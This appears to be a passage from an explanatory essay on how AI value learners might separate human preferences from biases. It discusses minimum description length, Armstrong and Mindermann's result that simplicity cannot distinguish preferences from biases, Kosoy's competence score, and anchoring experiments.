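| Ten rules and one for anchoring | 220 | 10 | 81 | 301 |
| The same, and a rule for each remaining miss | 420 | 0 | 0 | 420 |
| A full list of the choices | 0 | – | – | 1,000 |

One rule underfits, because listing the misses takes far more space than the rule saves. The ten extra rules at the end overfit, because each takes 20 bits and removes a miss that takes only about 8 bits to list. The rule for anchoring is worth including, because it takes 20 bits and saves about 206.

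However, the calculation doesn't show whether anchoring is a preference or an error. The rule takes about 20 bits and predicts the same choices whether the designer puts it in the reward function or in the planner, so the total is 301 either way. Simplicity fails to separate preferences from errors more generally, as the 2017 paper on Occam's razor shows. MDL was never meant to answer this question. Grünwald stresses that it doesn't assume that any of the hypotheses is true, and that it defines noise as whatever the current model leaves unexplained. The 40 choices that come from anchoring are therefore noise in the model with ten rules and a regularity in the model with eleven, although the shopper hasn't changed.

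The best number of rules also depends on how many choices the learner has seen. If it had seen only 100, and each set of rules got the same proportion wrong as before, one rule would take 92 bits, the full list 100, ten rules 229 and eleven rules 228, so the learner would choose the single rule. Grünwald defends preferring simple models for small samples as a good strategy, not as a claim that the world is simple. The learner's preference for a single rule is therefore poor evidence that the shopper has simple values.

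Whether the learner should include a rule also depends on the language used to state it. The anchoring rule takes 20 bits only if the language has a short way to refer to the last number the shopper saw. If the rule took more than 206 bits, the learner would do better to leave it out. Grünwald warns that the freedom to choose the language can make the simple version of MDL arbitrary, and he describes a refined version that removes the problem for many families of models. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) note a related difficulty for neural networks. The designer has to round the weights to some precision before encoding them, and the choice of precision affects the trade-off.

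A more serious weakness for value learning is that MDL counts every choice equally. Suppose two of the ten remaining misses occurred when the shopper refused to buy nuts because a friend had a dangerous allergy. A rule for such cases would take 20 bits to state and save about 14, so the learner would leave it out, even though the shopper might care more about protecting her friend than about all the chocolates she has ever bought.

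In statistics, overfitting is usually the greater danger. Grünwald explains that an overly simple model is likely to do about as well on new data as on old data, so its users know how far to trust it, whereas an overfitted model can fit the old data almost perfectly and fail badly on the new. But this comparison assumes that the new data come from the same source as the old. A powerful system creates situations that no shopper has faced, and a rule that was right about 80% of ordinary purchases may be wrong in nearly all of these new situations.

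### Whether the simple rule could be right

The single rule's 200 misses count against it as a prediction, but it might still describe what the shopper values, because she might dismiss all the choices it missed as habits and slips. The complexity thesis already faces the objection that people could discard many of their drives on reflection. That objection is stronger if people need a reason to adopt each drive as a preference, rather than only needing a reason to discard it.

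A defender of the thesis can answer that brains contain a huge amount of detail, and that all of it is extremely unlikely to reduce to a short rule. But much of that detail clearly has nothing to do with values. A person with Tourette's syndrome may swear at random, and some people get addicted to gambling more easily than others, yet few would count either tendency among the things those people value. The defender still needs an argument that a large part of the detail is relevant, even for people who would discard it.

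People who expect simple values may also be misapplying Occam's razor. It favours short theories about facts, but it gives no reason for a person to care about fewer things.

The designer's own uncertainty seems to matter more in practice. If the right values are simple but nobody knows which simple values they are, whatever the designer builds into the system has to represent all of that uncertainty, which is not simple. Utilitarians have had decades to turn their theory into exact criteria for pleasure and pain and have made little progress, though until recently they had little reason to try. So the objection weakens the claim that everyone's values must be complex, but it gives a designer little reason to build a learner that can represent only simple ones.

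### Using known biases to find the right level

If too much detail makes a learner treat people's mistakes as values, known mistakes might show how much detail to keep. The 2022 notes propose a search based on this idea, but their three writers warn that the notes are rough and "likely useless/incomprehensible to anyone else".

A value learner has to settle how abstract a learned preference should be. Suppose a woman hugs a friend at noon but not at one o'clock in the same place. A learner that ignores the time will find her inconsistent, while one that includes it may conclude that she prefers hugging at noon. *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* describes the same dilemma with food. "I like cake better than cookies" is general enough to produce contradictions, such as circular preferences. "I like cake better than cookies at this precise moment" avoids them but is little help in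 predicting what the person would want tomorrow.

The rough notes use scope neglect to choose between levels. People often offer about the same amount of money to save a few thousand birds as to save many times that number. If they want to save as many birds as possible, this is a bias. If they want the most pleasure from saving birds at the lowest cost, they are perfectly rational. Because most people who study scope neglect call it a bias, the notes conclude that the true preference is to save birds, even though it fits behaviour less well. They compare values to the specification of HTTP, the protocol web browsers use, and the brain to a program that implements it and has a bug wherever it departs from the specification.

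The notes then outline two searches, both of which start from a list of known biases:

- One search starts with the most abstract preferences and adds detail until the learned preferences show all the biases on the list. The notes call the result the "lowest complexity perfect fit".
- The other starts with full detail and removes it until the biases appear, which gives the most complex preferences that still show them.

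According to the notes, people's actual preferences lie somewhere between the two results. In the chocolate shop, a learner that includes every detail in the customer's preferences misses the anchoring, because it treats her as valuing the box more after ticket 88. If the learner leaves the ticket out of her preferences, her offers look inconsistent and the bias becomes visible. If it keeps removing detail until only "wants money" remains, it also loses her desire for chocolate.

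The notes are not entirely consistent. They recommend stopping at a lower complexity than the simplest perfect fit, yet they place people's actual preferences at a higher one. They also present the test as protection against underfitting, but the scope neglect example suggests that it mainly protects against overfitting, since biases vanish when the learner keeps too much detail.

The larger problem is that the search needs some knowledge of human values before it can find the level at which to learn them. To list scope neglect as a bias, for example, someone must already have decided that people want to save birds rather than buy a pleasant feeling. The notes suggest that the learner might need to know only the "shape" of each inconsistency, not what it is about. But this could mislead the learner, since a traveller who visits three cities in turn and then returns to one of them may seem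 to have circular preferences when she has made no mistake.

The search can still be useful despite this circularity. If people can agree on a few dozen clear errors, a learner could use them to choose a level of detail and then apply that level to choices nobody has labelled. This would work only if one level suits every kind of value. For example, a person's taste in cake may depend on the time of day while her loyalty to a friend does not, so a level that suits one could easily be wrong for the other.

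### Why ordinary regularisation may not find it

Neural networks often have far more parameters than they need, yet they can still generalise well. Engineers encourage this with regularisation, which refers to methods that discourage a network from fitting chance patterns in its training data. For example, they may penalise large weights, or set some data aside and stop training when the network's predictions on those data start to get worse. A designer might hope that the same methods would stop a value learner at the right level of detail.

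However, these methods select for good predictions, which are not enough. Suppose the designer trains a learner on half of the customer's raffle tickets and tests it on the rest. A learner that records a taste for high numbers will do as well on the test as one that records a steady value distorted by anchoring. A penalty for large weights won't necessarily favour the steady value either.

People favour it because they describe each other in terms of beliefs, wants and mistakes, a habit the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. A sufficiently detailed account of the atoms in the customer's body would also predict her offers, but without mentioning any wants, and so without any mistakes. A network flexible enough to learn human values is probably also flexible enough to predict people in a way that looks nothing like how they understand each other.

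A designer could write a penalty that favours the intentional stance, but it would have to be far more complicated than a penalty for large weights. If a second network learned the penalty from examples, the designer would need to check that it had learned the right one, which is the original problem again. This argument is plausible but not a proof. Human brains also have limited resources for predicting other people, so describing people in terms of wants and mistakes may be an efficient way to predict them, and a network under pressure to be compact might learn something similar. Experiments could test how far ordinary regularisation pushes a network towards such a description.

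## Why does the simplest account of behaviour not separate preferences from biases?

A rule for anchoring takes 20 bits whether a designer puts it in the shopper's reward function or in her planner, so the length of the account can't show where the rule belongs. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with everything a person does, and that some of the shortest ways to divide her behaviour into preferences and biases are absurd. They also conjecture that any sensible division is longer than the absurd ones.

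### Any wants fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann give the learner an easy version of the problem. The person acts in an environment with a set of states, a finite set of actions, and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. Each action in each state has a reward between −1 and 1. The learner already knows the environment and the person's whole policy π, including what she would do in situations that never arise, so it could learn nothing more about her behaviour from further experiments. It only has to find a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

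Their theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The proof takes one line. Let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function goes in. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function, and whatever a learner concludes about a person's wants depends on what it assumes about her planner. A Bayesian learner runs into the same gap. The probability of a policy given a reward function is a sum over planners,

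P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) × P(p),

and it has no value until someone supplies P(p), the prior probability of each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as an instance of David Hume's point that facts about what is don't settle what ought to be without a further assumption.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward doesn't change a person's preferences, so a learner doesn't need to tell the original rewards from the doubled ones. A rational person's choices in one environment may fit several different reward functions, but her choices in enough other environments would show which one is hers. When nobody knows how rational she is, other environments don't help, because each of those reward functions can still fit her choices if it is paired with a suitable planner.

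### A worked example

Suppose a canteen puts fruit at eye level on some days and cake on others, with the other option on a lower shelf. One customer always takes whatever is at eye level. This world has two states (fruit days and cake days) and two actions (take fruit or take cake). Suppose also that the sensible account is that she wants fruit and the shelf distracts her. The table gives this account and four others that produce the same choices.

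| Decomposition | Rewards | Planner | What a system that maximises the rewards would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Fruit 1, cake 0 | Adds 1.5 to whatever is at eye level, then picks the higher score | Fruit every day |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Takes whatever is at eye level, whatever the rewards | Anything |
| Greedy | 1 for whatever is at eye level, 0 for the other | Picks the higher reward | Whatever is at eye level |
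| Anti-greedy | −1 for whatever is at eye level, 0 for the other | Picks the lower reward | Whatever is on the lower shelf |
| Negated sensible | Fruit −1, cake 0 | Reverses the sign of every reward, then works like the sensible planner | Cake every day |

On a cake day, for example, the sensible planner scores fruit at 1 and cake at 0 + 1.5, so the customer chooses the cake.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy decompositions degenerate, and similar ones exist for any policy. The indifferent decomposition is (p_π, 0), where p_π outputs π for every reward function. The greedy one is (p_g, R_π), where R_π gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and p_g picks the action with the highest immediate reward. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of every reward and then applies p, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If p(R) =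 π, then −p(−R) = p(R) = π as well. Applied to the greedy decomposition, this gives the anti-greedy one, (−p_g, −R_π), in which the customer picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and −R_π gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else.

A system that knows nothing about her planner has no safe way to serve her. If it gives her fruit but she values fruit at −1 and cake at 1, its regret (the value lost compared with the best choice) is 2, the largest possible. Tossing a coin reduces its worst-case expected regret to 1, and no other strategy does better. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a general version in 2017, showing that for any policy there is some reward function for which the regret is at least half of the worst possible. One conference reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* thought the paper's similar result added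 little to theirs, and advised more emphasis on the part about simplicity.

### Why the absurd decompositions are short

Results that hold when a learner assumes nothing usually stop holding once it prefers simple hypotheses. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong writes that he initially thought Kolmogorov complexity might help here too. It doesn't, and the argument for why has two steps.

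The first step is that every decomposition contains the policy. Anyone who has p and R can run p on R and get π, so

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where c is the length of the instruction to do so. No decomposition can be much shorter than the policy alone.

Second, each degenerate decomposition is the policy with a short wrapper around it. For the indifferent one, the wrapper is "ignore the rewards and run π", together with a reward function that always returns 0. For the greedy one, the reward function takes a state and an action, runs π on the state, and returns 1 if the result matches the action and 0 otherwise. The greedy planner is a loop that tries each action and keeps the best. The anti-greedy decomposition adds two minus signs to the greedy one. All three are therefore at most a constant longer than the shortest possible decomposition. If a person's policy took a billion bits to describe,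 a few hundred bits of wrapper would barely change the total.

Negation also adds very little complexity. Two minus signs turn a program for (p, R) into a program for (−p, −R), and the same change turns it back, so the complexities of the two differ by at most a constant. The account in which the customer wants fruit and gets distracted by cake is therefore about as simple as the one in which she hates fruit and systematically misjudges how to avoid it, and a system that picked the wrong account would work against her.

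### What remains a conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible decomposition is longer than the degenerate ones, but they can't prove it because "sensible" has no formal definition. They call a decomposition sensible if it agrees with human judgements about rationality, and they point out that a formal definition would probably already solve the problem.

Their main argument concerns how much a sensible decomposition has to contain. Any decomposition determines how far the person falls short of her own goals in each state s:

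Reg(p, R)(s) = V*(s) − V^π(s),

where V* is the value, according to R, of acting perfectly from s onwards and V^π is the value of what she actually does. In the canteen, if each day counts separately, the sensible decomposition gives a regret of 0 on fruit days and 1 on cake days. The negated one gives 1 on fruit days and 0 on cake days. The indifferent and greedy ones give 0 every day, and the anti-greedy one gives 1 every day. (The paper gives −1 for the last of these, but regret by its own definition can't be negative.) Bias is therefore a quantity that the decomposition stores and the policy doesn't.

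For a real person, this quantity would be much more complicated. It would have to reflect, for instance, why anchoring seems to affect offers for chocolate more than offers for wine, and how strongly it affects that person rather than a group on average. The ease with which people notice each other's mistakes is poor evidence that a program for noticing them would be short. Social skills also feel simple, yet programmers have found them very hard to specify.

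A large amount of information about bias doesn't settle the question by itself, because a human policy is also enormous and might already contain that information. A decomposition is enough to compute both the policy and the regret function, which together take roughly K(π) + K(Reg | π) bits to describe. The conjecture therefore depends on whether K(Reg | π) is large. If a short program could identify all of someone's mistakes from a complete account of her behaviour, the sensible decomposition would take only slightly more bits to describe than the policy. An earlier version of the paper assumed that no such program exists. The reviewer called this a strong assumption and noted that the constants involved could be large, but found the explanation in the response to the reviews convincing.

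Armstrong and Mindermann give another reason to doubt that a short program could separate preferences from biases: people disagree about which choices are irrational, both across cultures and with their own earlier judgements. Any particular set of verdicts therefore depends on many decisions that the behaviour doesn't settle. This reason is weaker if many sets of verdicts would be acceptable. If a million decompositions are good enough, finding any one of them takes about 20 fewer bits than finding a particular one.

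The other reason is that philosophers and economists have long looked for such a method and failed to find one. The most explicit attempt, the economic theory of revealed preference, derives what people want from what they choose by assuming that they choose rationally. It therefore implies that anyone who fails to reach an achievable goal wanted to fail. This long record of failure is fairly weak evidence, because nobody has ever had a complete human policy to work from.

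### More information than behaviour contains

Armstrong (2021) argues in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* that a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than her behaviour does, so anyone who infers them from behaviour has to get the missing information from another source.

In Armstrong's toy model, a bidder takes part in auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, which gives her a reason to bid exactly what the item is worth to her. She values her favourite kind of chocolate at €40 and the other kind at €30. The auctioneer calls milk chocolate "sweet" and dark chocolate "sour", and randomly mentions either 60 or 0 before each sale. Hearing 60 raises her bid by €10, and hearing 0 lowers it by €10.

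| Announcement | Bid if she prefers milk | Bid if she prefers dark |
|---|---|---|
| 60, sweet | €50 | €40 |
| 0, sweet | €30 | €20 |
| 60, sour | €40 | €50 |
| 0, sour | €20 | €30 |

Suppose a learner sees the bids in the middle column. The random number may affect them because the bidder has a bias, or because she enjoys naming prices close to numbers she has just heard, a pleasure worth €10 to her. She may bid more for milk chocolate because she really prefers it. She may instead prefer dark chocolate and have a bias about words, so that "sweet" raises her bid for milk from €30 to €40 and "sour" lowers her bid for dark from €40 to €30. Or the words may change how much she enjoys eating the chocolate, by the same amounts. The two explanations of the number's effect and the three of the higher milk bids make six combinations, and all six produce the same four bids.

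If the six combinations are equally likely, identifying the right one takes log₂(6), or about 2.6, bits of information. That information matters to anyone buying her a present, because if the chocolate comes without a description, she would prefer milk under two of the combinations and dark under the other four.

The missing information might be small. If each of 300 patterns in someone's behaviour needed only a yes or no to the question "is this a bias?", the answers would fit in 300 bits, which is less than 40 bytes. The amount would grow if the answers varied with the situation. For example, trusting confident speakers might be a mistake with salesmen but reasonable with surgeons.

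The auctioneer could try to tell a preference from a bias by letting the bidder choose which number to mention. A bidder who enjoys naming prices near the number would choose 0, so that she could have that pleasure and still bid low. A bidder who knows she is prone to anchoring would choose her own valuation, €30 or €40, to cancel the effect. A bidder who is prone to anchoring but doesn't know it would pick a number at random. If she picks her own valuation, we could describe her as fully rational only by adding another odd pleasure, which looks contrived.

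Armstrong replies that it looks contrived because observers already assume a lot about people. They assume that people want more money and are fairly good at getting it, and that people either notice a stray number's influence or consider the number irrelevant. Without such assumptions, human intuitions about which account is simpler are unreliable. A program that specified the god Thor's mind would be far longer than one for Maxwell's equations, even though Thor may sound like the simpler explanation of lightning. The bidder's choice of number was also part of her policy, which the theorem already allows the learner to know in full.

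The proofs show only that full rationality comes within a constant of the best explanation of the behaviour, so Armstrong goes further than they do when he writes that it "will always be a better explanation".

Preferences and biases together contain more than behaviour, even though behaviour includes a person's accent, her gait and thousands of other details that have nothing to do with what she wants. The planner has to reproduce those details, so the planner and the reward function together still contain everything in the policy. The reward function alone may be much simpler than the policy, and it is the only part a helpful system needs to serve. But its simplicity doesn't help a learner choose it, because the simplest reward function gives 0 to everything.

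### Could the sensible account be the shortest after all?

Much the same argument seems to apply to physics, where few people think Occam's razor fails. Physicists explain the history of the universe with laws and starting conditions. An empty void and a law that makes every event happen would explain the same history. So would laws that do nothing and starting conditions that contain the whole history. Each of these two explanations is only slightly longer than the shortest description of that history, and physicists have not found a complete set of laws after centuries of trying.

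Occam's razor can still work in physics if the shortest description of history uses the true laws, because the absurd alternatives then have to include that description and are slightly longer. The same could be true of people if the shortest program that produces the canteen customer's behaviour stores her wants and her planner and runs the planner on the wants. Each degenerate decomposition would then contain the sensible one plus a wrapper, so a strict preference for brevity would pick the sensible one. Nothing that Armstrong and Mindermann prove rules this out, though their conjecture does.

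A physicist with unlimited data and computing power could predict everything, which is most of what she wants from a theory. She also uses laws to work out what would have happened if things had gone differently. A complete policy already provides this information about a person, because it includes what the person would do in situations that never arise. But a learner that could predict the person perfectly would still have to decide which of the person's choices were mistakes.

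For the simplest account to separate preferences from biases, the brain would also have to be built, at least approximately, as a store of wants and a separate planner. The shortest program for human behaviour seems more likely to have many interacting parts, such as habits, drives, memories and social reflexes, with no labels for which a helpful system should serve and which it should correct. If Turner is right that one learning process produces both values and biases, the separation is even less likely. There may also be a very large number of decompositions of about the same length, and it would be a striking coincidence if the sensible one were the shortest. That last argument treats them all as equally likely to be the shortest, so it won't persuade someone who expects the sensible one to be special for some other reason. The conjecture is probably true, but the evidence for it is mostly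 indirect.

### Other measures of simplicity

A programming language with a single symbol for the sensible decomposition would reverse the result, but only because the language would already contain the normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to languages in which certain basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function or reversing a sign, can be written in few bits. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition.

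Perhaps a learner should count running time as well as length. The greedy decomposition looks wasteful by this standard, because its planner tries every action and its reward function runs the whole policy each time. An appendix to the paper considers two measures:

Kt = length + log₂(running time)

KT = length + running time

The indifferent decomposition does well on both Kt and KT because its planner doesn't use the rewards, so it takes about as long to run as the policy. The greedy decomposition needs about 1,000 runs of the policy for a person with 1,000 possible actions, which adds only about 10 bits to Kt but a great deal to KT. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid the extra time by letting the planner read the reward function's code. When the planner finds code that runs π and compares the result with an action, it runs π once and takes the action π returns. They only sketch this proof,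 which depends on planners being able to do this, but the indifferent decomposition doesn't need its planner to read code.

Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either. The indifferent decomposition has the simplest possible reward function, and the greedy one has a very simple planner. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex doesn't rule out degenerate decompositions. In the canteen example, the planner could ignore the rewards on fruit days and be greedy on cake days.

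These results concern measures of description length, but engineers regularise neural networks in other ways. In a note introducing Armstrong's post, Rohin Shah writes that the proof doesn't clearly extend to every kind of regularisation, though he thinks it suggests that other kinds wouldn't be enough either.

### Requiring people to be good at getting what they want

The degenerate decompositions are obviously implausible. If a man picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, an anti-greedy account implies that he wanted to stab himself and failed. A designer could exclude such accounts by requiring that a person's policy serve their reward function better than random behaviour would. The zero reward fails this test because every policy serves it equally well, and the anti-greedy reward fails because the person's policy is the worst possible one for it.

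The greedy decomposition still passes, because her policy is optimal for R_π. A designer could exclude it by also specifying that people are not always rational, and a couple of bits are enough to rule out all three degenerate cases. But many other bad accounts remain. Armstrong gives the example of a nearly rational person with an anti-anchoring bias, who names prices far from the numbers she has heard. He expects that account to be simpler than the true one, which has to include all her other biases as well. Excluding bad accounts one at a time until only good ones were left would amount to writing human values by hand.

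A more hopeful view is that a few general tests, applied to many examples, could remove most of the bad accounts at once. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns learners that make no assumptions. Armstrong later worked on a research agenda for finding useful ones. Nobody has yet written down a set of tests that clearly works.

IRL commonly assumes that people are rational apart from random noise. This assumption is too strong because it leaves no room for systematic errors. Suppose a shopper values a keyboard at $25, and her offers vary around that figure with a standard deviation of $5. If she first hears the last two digits of her social security number, her offers move a quarter of the way towards that number in dollars. Across similar shoppers with different digits, the average offer would be about $31, and after enough offers, random noise can't explain the extra $6.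 The learner is left with two explanations. Either the keyboard is worth $25 to each shopper and the number distorts her offers, or the keyboard is worth more to shoppers with higher numbers. With the same random noise added, both explanations fit the offers equally well.

### Kosoy's score

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a more precise way to require competence. It forms part of PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), a plan for an AI system that identifies the person who created it, infers her goals from what she did before it existed, and then helps her to achieve them. Kosoy's method has no planner. It scores each candidate utility function U, which here plays the role of a reward function, by

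P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[a random policy does at least as well on U as the person does].

The numerator lowers the score of complex goals, and the denominator raises the score of goals that the person achieves unusually well. Halving the share of random policies that do as well as she does offsets one extra bit of complexity.

Suppose the customer eats at the canteen for 20 working days, and cake is at eye level on the four Fridays. She takes fruit 16 times and cake four times. If we choose a policy at random by tossing a coin for each day, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely policies.

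| Goal | Random policies that do at least as well | Credit (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Getting fruit | 6,196 | 7.4 |
| Avoiding fruit | 1,047,225 | 0.0 |
| Nothing | 1,048,576 | 0 |
| Getting whatever is at eye level | 1 | 20 |
| Avoiding whatever is at eye level | 1,048,576 | 0 |

The score removes several of the absurd accounts. The anti-greedy goal and the negated sensible goal get essentially no credit, because she is bad at both. The empty goal gets no credit either, but it is so simple that "getting fruit" beats it only if "getting fruit" takes fewer than 7.4 extra bits to state. A longer record of her lunches would raise that limit and settle which of the two wins.

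But the score doesn't remove the greedy account. "Getting whatever is at eye level" gains 12.6 bits more than "getting fruit", so it scores higher unless it takes at least that many more bits to state, and a longer record would increase its lead. Kosoy's plan relies partly on goals being more complex when they include someone's biases. That is true here, but when a bias follows a short rule and appears often, the gain makes up for the extra complexity. If she had taken cake on four days with no pattern, a goal that included those lapses would have to list them. There are 4,845 ways to choose four days out of 20, so the list would take about 12.2 bits, which nearly cancels the gain. Including random slips in the goal therefore barely changes the score, but the score counts systematic biases as things she wants.

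These numbers depend on treating all random policies as equally likely, and which distribution to use is still an open question. If short policies were more likely, the credit for copying a policy would fall to about the policy's length, which would roughly cancel the penalty for describing it. The credit for "getting fruit" would shrink similarly, because "always take fruit" is also a short policy. The score would then hardly separate the two goals.

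Other errors would remain under any version. People are good at acquiring money whatever they want it for, so a learner that rewards competence may mistake money for an end in itself. People can also do worse than random at something they care about. If human activity made a catastrophe more likely than random behaviour would, a learner that strictly required competence would treat this as evidence against people wanting to avoid the catastrophe.

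### Looking inside the person

The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, yet people manage to work out what others want. As *Three anchorings* notes, almost everyone agrees that the effect of an irrelevant number on someone's offer is a bias, and no one argues that people value naming prices close to numbers they've heard recently. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions they didn't learn from observation.

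Some of these assumptions may concern what happens inside a person, which a policy does not describe. *Anchoring vs Taste* describes someone who would pay a different amount for a chocolate depending on whether it contains nuts and on whether she has seen a film in which chocolate sells for £0.01 or for £100. Her behaviour alone does not show that the two influences work differently. The nuts affect her valuation through her model of the situation, while the price in the film bypasses that model. This suggests that her response to nuts is a preference and her response to the film is a bias. An artificial agent could behave in exactly the same way even if the film affected its valuation through its model and the nuts bypassed it. By the same test, its response to the film would be a preference and its response to nuts would be a bias.

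Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, but he is playing with great confidence. She calls his bet. She may want his money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and believe, based on his manner, that he has the better hand. Her reward function in one case is the negative of the other. If Alice were a program, its code might show whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, as long as the variable names were accurate. Brains don't have named variables, so someone would have to work out what each part represents.

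Even complete knowledge of an agent's internal workings may not be enough to separate its preferences from its biases. Armstrong imagines an agent whose entire program is to press one button until an outsider operates a switch, then press a second button until the outsider operates it again, and so on. The agent may want to press the first button, in which case the switch works like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from a tiresome obligation. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys pressing. The program is consistent with all three readings. A human brain has far more structure, and some of it may well support one reading of a person's behaviour over the others, but an observer would first have to decide which kinds of structure count as signs of a preference.

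## Which biased choices express values and which do not?

"Pseudo-preference" is only a working label, as economists and psychologists have no settled term for the patterns it covers. They call them mistakes, context-dependent preferences or constructed preferences, depending partly on what they think anyone should do about them. The label also combines two tests that can give different results. One is whether the person would endorse the pattern, and the other is whether it shifts with irrelevant features of the situation. For example, an addict's craving can stay the same for years without her ever endorsing it, while a customer whose offer rose with the number on her raffle ticket may feel that the offer was exactly right.

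Preferences can also shift for good reasons. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes rats that dislike intensely salty tastes until they run short of salt, and then both want and like them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, a guest called Erna declines the last apple in a basket out of politeness, but would take it if the basket also held an orange. The orange changes her choice even though she doesn't pick it, which breaks a standard rule of consistent choice, but she has made no mistake.

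### Would people keep the pattern on reflection?

Anchoring is the easiest case, because hardly anyone who learned that the number on a raffle ticket had doubled her offer would want to keep the effect. Framing is similar. *Laboratory Experiments* presents a problem by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people imagine a disease that will probably kill 600. One programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. Most people choose the certain programme. When the same outcomes are described as deaths (400 die for certain, or there is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies), most choose the gamble. A person who sees both descriptions side by side will probably agree that she should change one of her answers. But she still has to decide which one, and a learner can't tell from the inconsistency alone whether she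 is cautious.

Scope neglect, such as offering about the same amount to save birds however many are at stake, would probably change on reflection. Most donors would agree that saving more birds matters more. They might still refuse to pay a hundred times as much to save a hundred times as many, so their considered view could lie anywhere between offering a fixed amount and offering an amount proportional to the number of birds.

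Hyperbolic discounting mixes a possible value with a probable error. Someone may prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but also prefer two apples in 51 days to one in 50. The standard economic model divides value by (1 + r) for each day of delay, so it can't produce both choices, because if 1 is greater than 2/(1 + r), the order stays the same when both options are delayed by another 50 days. A hyperbolic model divides by (1 + kt), where t is the delay in days. With k = 2, one apple today scores 1 and two tomorrow score 0.67, while one apple in 50 days scores 0.0099 and two in 51 days score 0.0194. When day 50 arrives, she will take the single apple instead of waiting a day for two. On reflection, she might well keep some impatience, but she would probably want to stop reversing her choice, because doing so defeats her plans.

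Addiction seems a clearer case when the addict wishes she didn't want the drug, an example Sotala takes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Wanting and liking also involve different processes in the brain, so she may crave a drug she no longer enjoys. Another addict might enjoy the drug and not want to stop. Her friends might call her desire a disease, but under the endorsement test it would count as a preference unless they could show that she was misinformed or that the drug had damaged her judgement.

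Loss aversion means that people weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Someone might pay at most $4 for a mug but refuse to sell it for less than $8 once she owns it. She might drop this habit if she thought about it, especially if she traded mugs for a living. But she probably wouldn't want to feel the same about losing her home as about failing to get a similar one. So even for one person, loss aversion can be a mistake in some choices and express her values in others.

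The word "bias" is most misleading when applied to partiality toward one's own family. A mother who would save her own child before two strangers is acting on her own preferences, even though she departs from an impartial moral theory. Few parents would give up this partiality on reflection, though many would agree that they shouldn't hire an unqualified nephew.

### Orderly prices from an arbitrary start

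These verdicts are guesses about what people would say. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) gives strong evidence that a learner can't avoid such guesses by checking whether behaviour is consistent. That test would work if pseudo-preferences were erratic and real preferences orderly.

They showed six products to 55 business students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Each student wrote down whether she would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of her social security number, and then the most she would pay for it. The sales were real, but each student could buy at most one product. A random device decided whether the yes-or-no answer or the stated maximum would count. If the maximum counted, a random draw set the price, and the student bought the product only if her maximum was at least that high. Since her maximum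 didn't affect the price she paid, she had no reason to misstate it.

| Product | Average offer, lowest fifth of numbers | Average offer, highest fifth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 | 3.0 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 | 3.5 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 | 3.2 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 | 3.2 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 | 2.3 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 | 2.2 |

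Social security numbers have nothing to do with taste in wine, so the groups should have had much the same tastes. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* concludes that the same person can value an item at $10 or $30 depending on historical accidents. Yet within each group, the students ranked the items sensibly. More than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one, even though students with high numbers offered more for the trackball than students with low numbers offered for the keyboard.

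The students may not have known what the products were worth, so Ariely and colleagues ran a test in which people knew exactly what they were pricing. They played an unpleasant 30-second tone to 132 people at MIT, then asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. The rest saw no price. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept for tones of 10, 30 and 60 seconds, nine times in all. The average was 40 cents after the 10-cent anchor, 44 cents with no anchor and 60 cents after the 50-cent anchor. Across their experiments, Ariely and colleagues found that experience didn't eliminate the effect and that markets didn't necessarily reduce it.

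They suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices rather than a single one. Suppose a student would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the average wine, and her number ends in 25. She may decide, for whatever reason, that she would buy it for $25. She will then price the rare wine above $25 to stay consistent, and remember both prices the next time she shops. If she remembered every choice and always respected their order, she would never contradict herself, so a learner that checked only for contradictions would accept her prices as real preferences.

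The experiments don't show that people's values in general are arbitrary. The correlations between number and offer ranged from 0.32 to 0.52, so the number accounted for roughly 10% to 27% of the variation in offers. Naming a dollar price is also an unusual way to express values. Nearly all the students could say which option was better, though they had no ready answer when asked how much they would pay.

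### What happens when people hear the arguments

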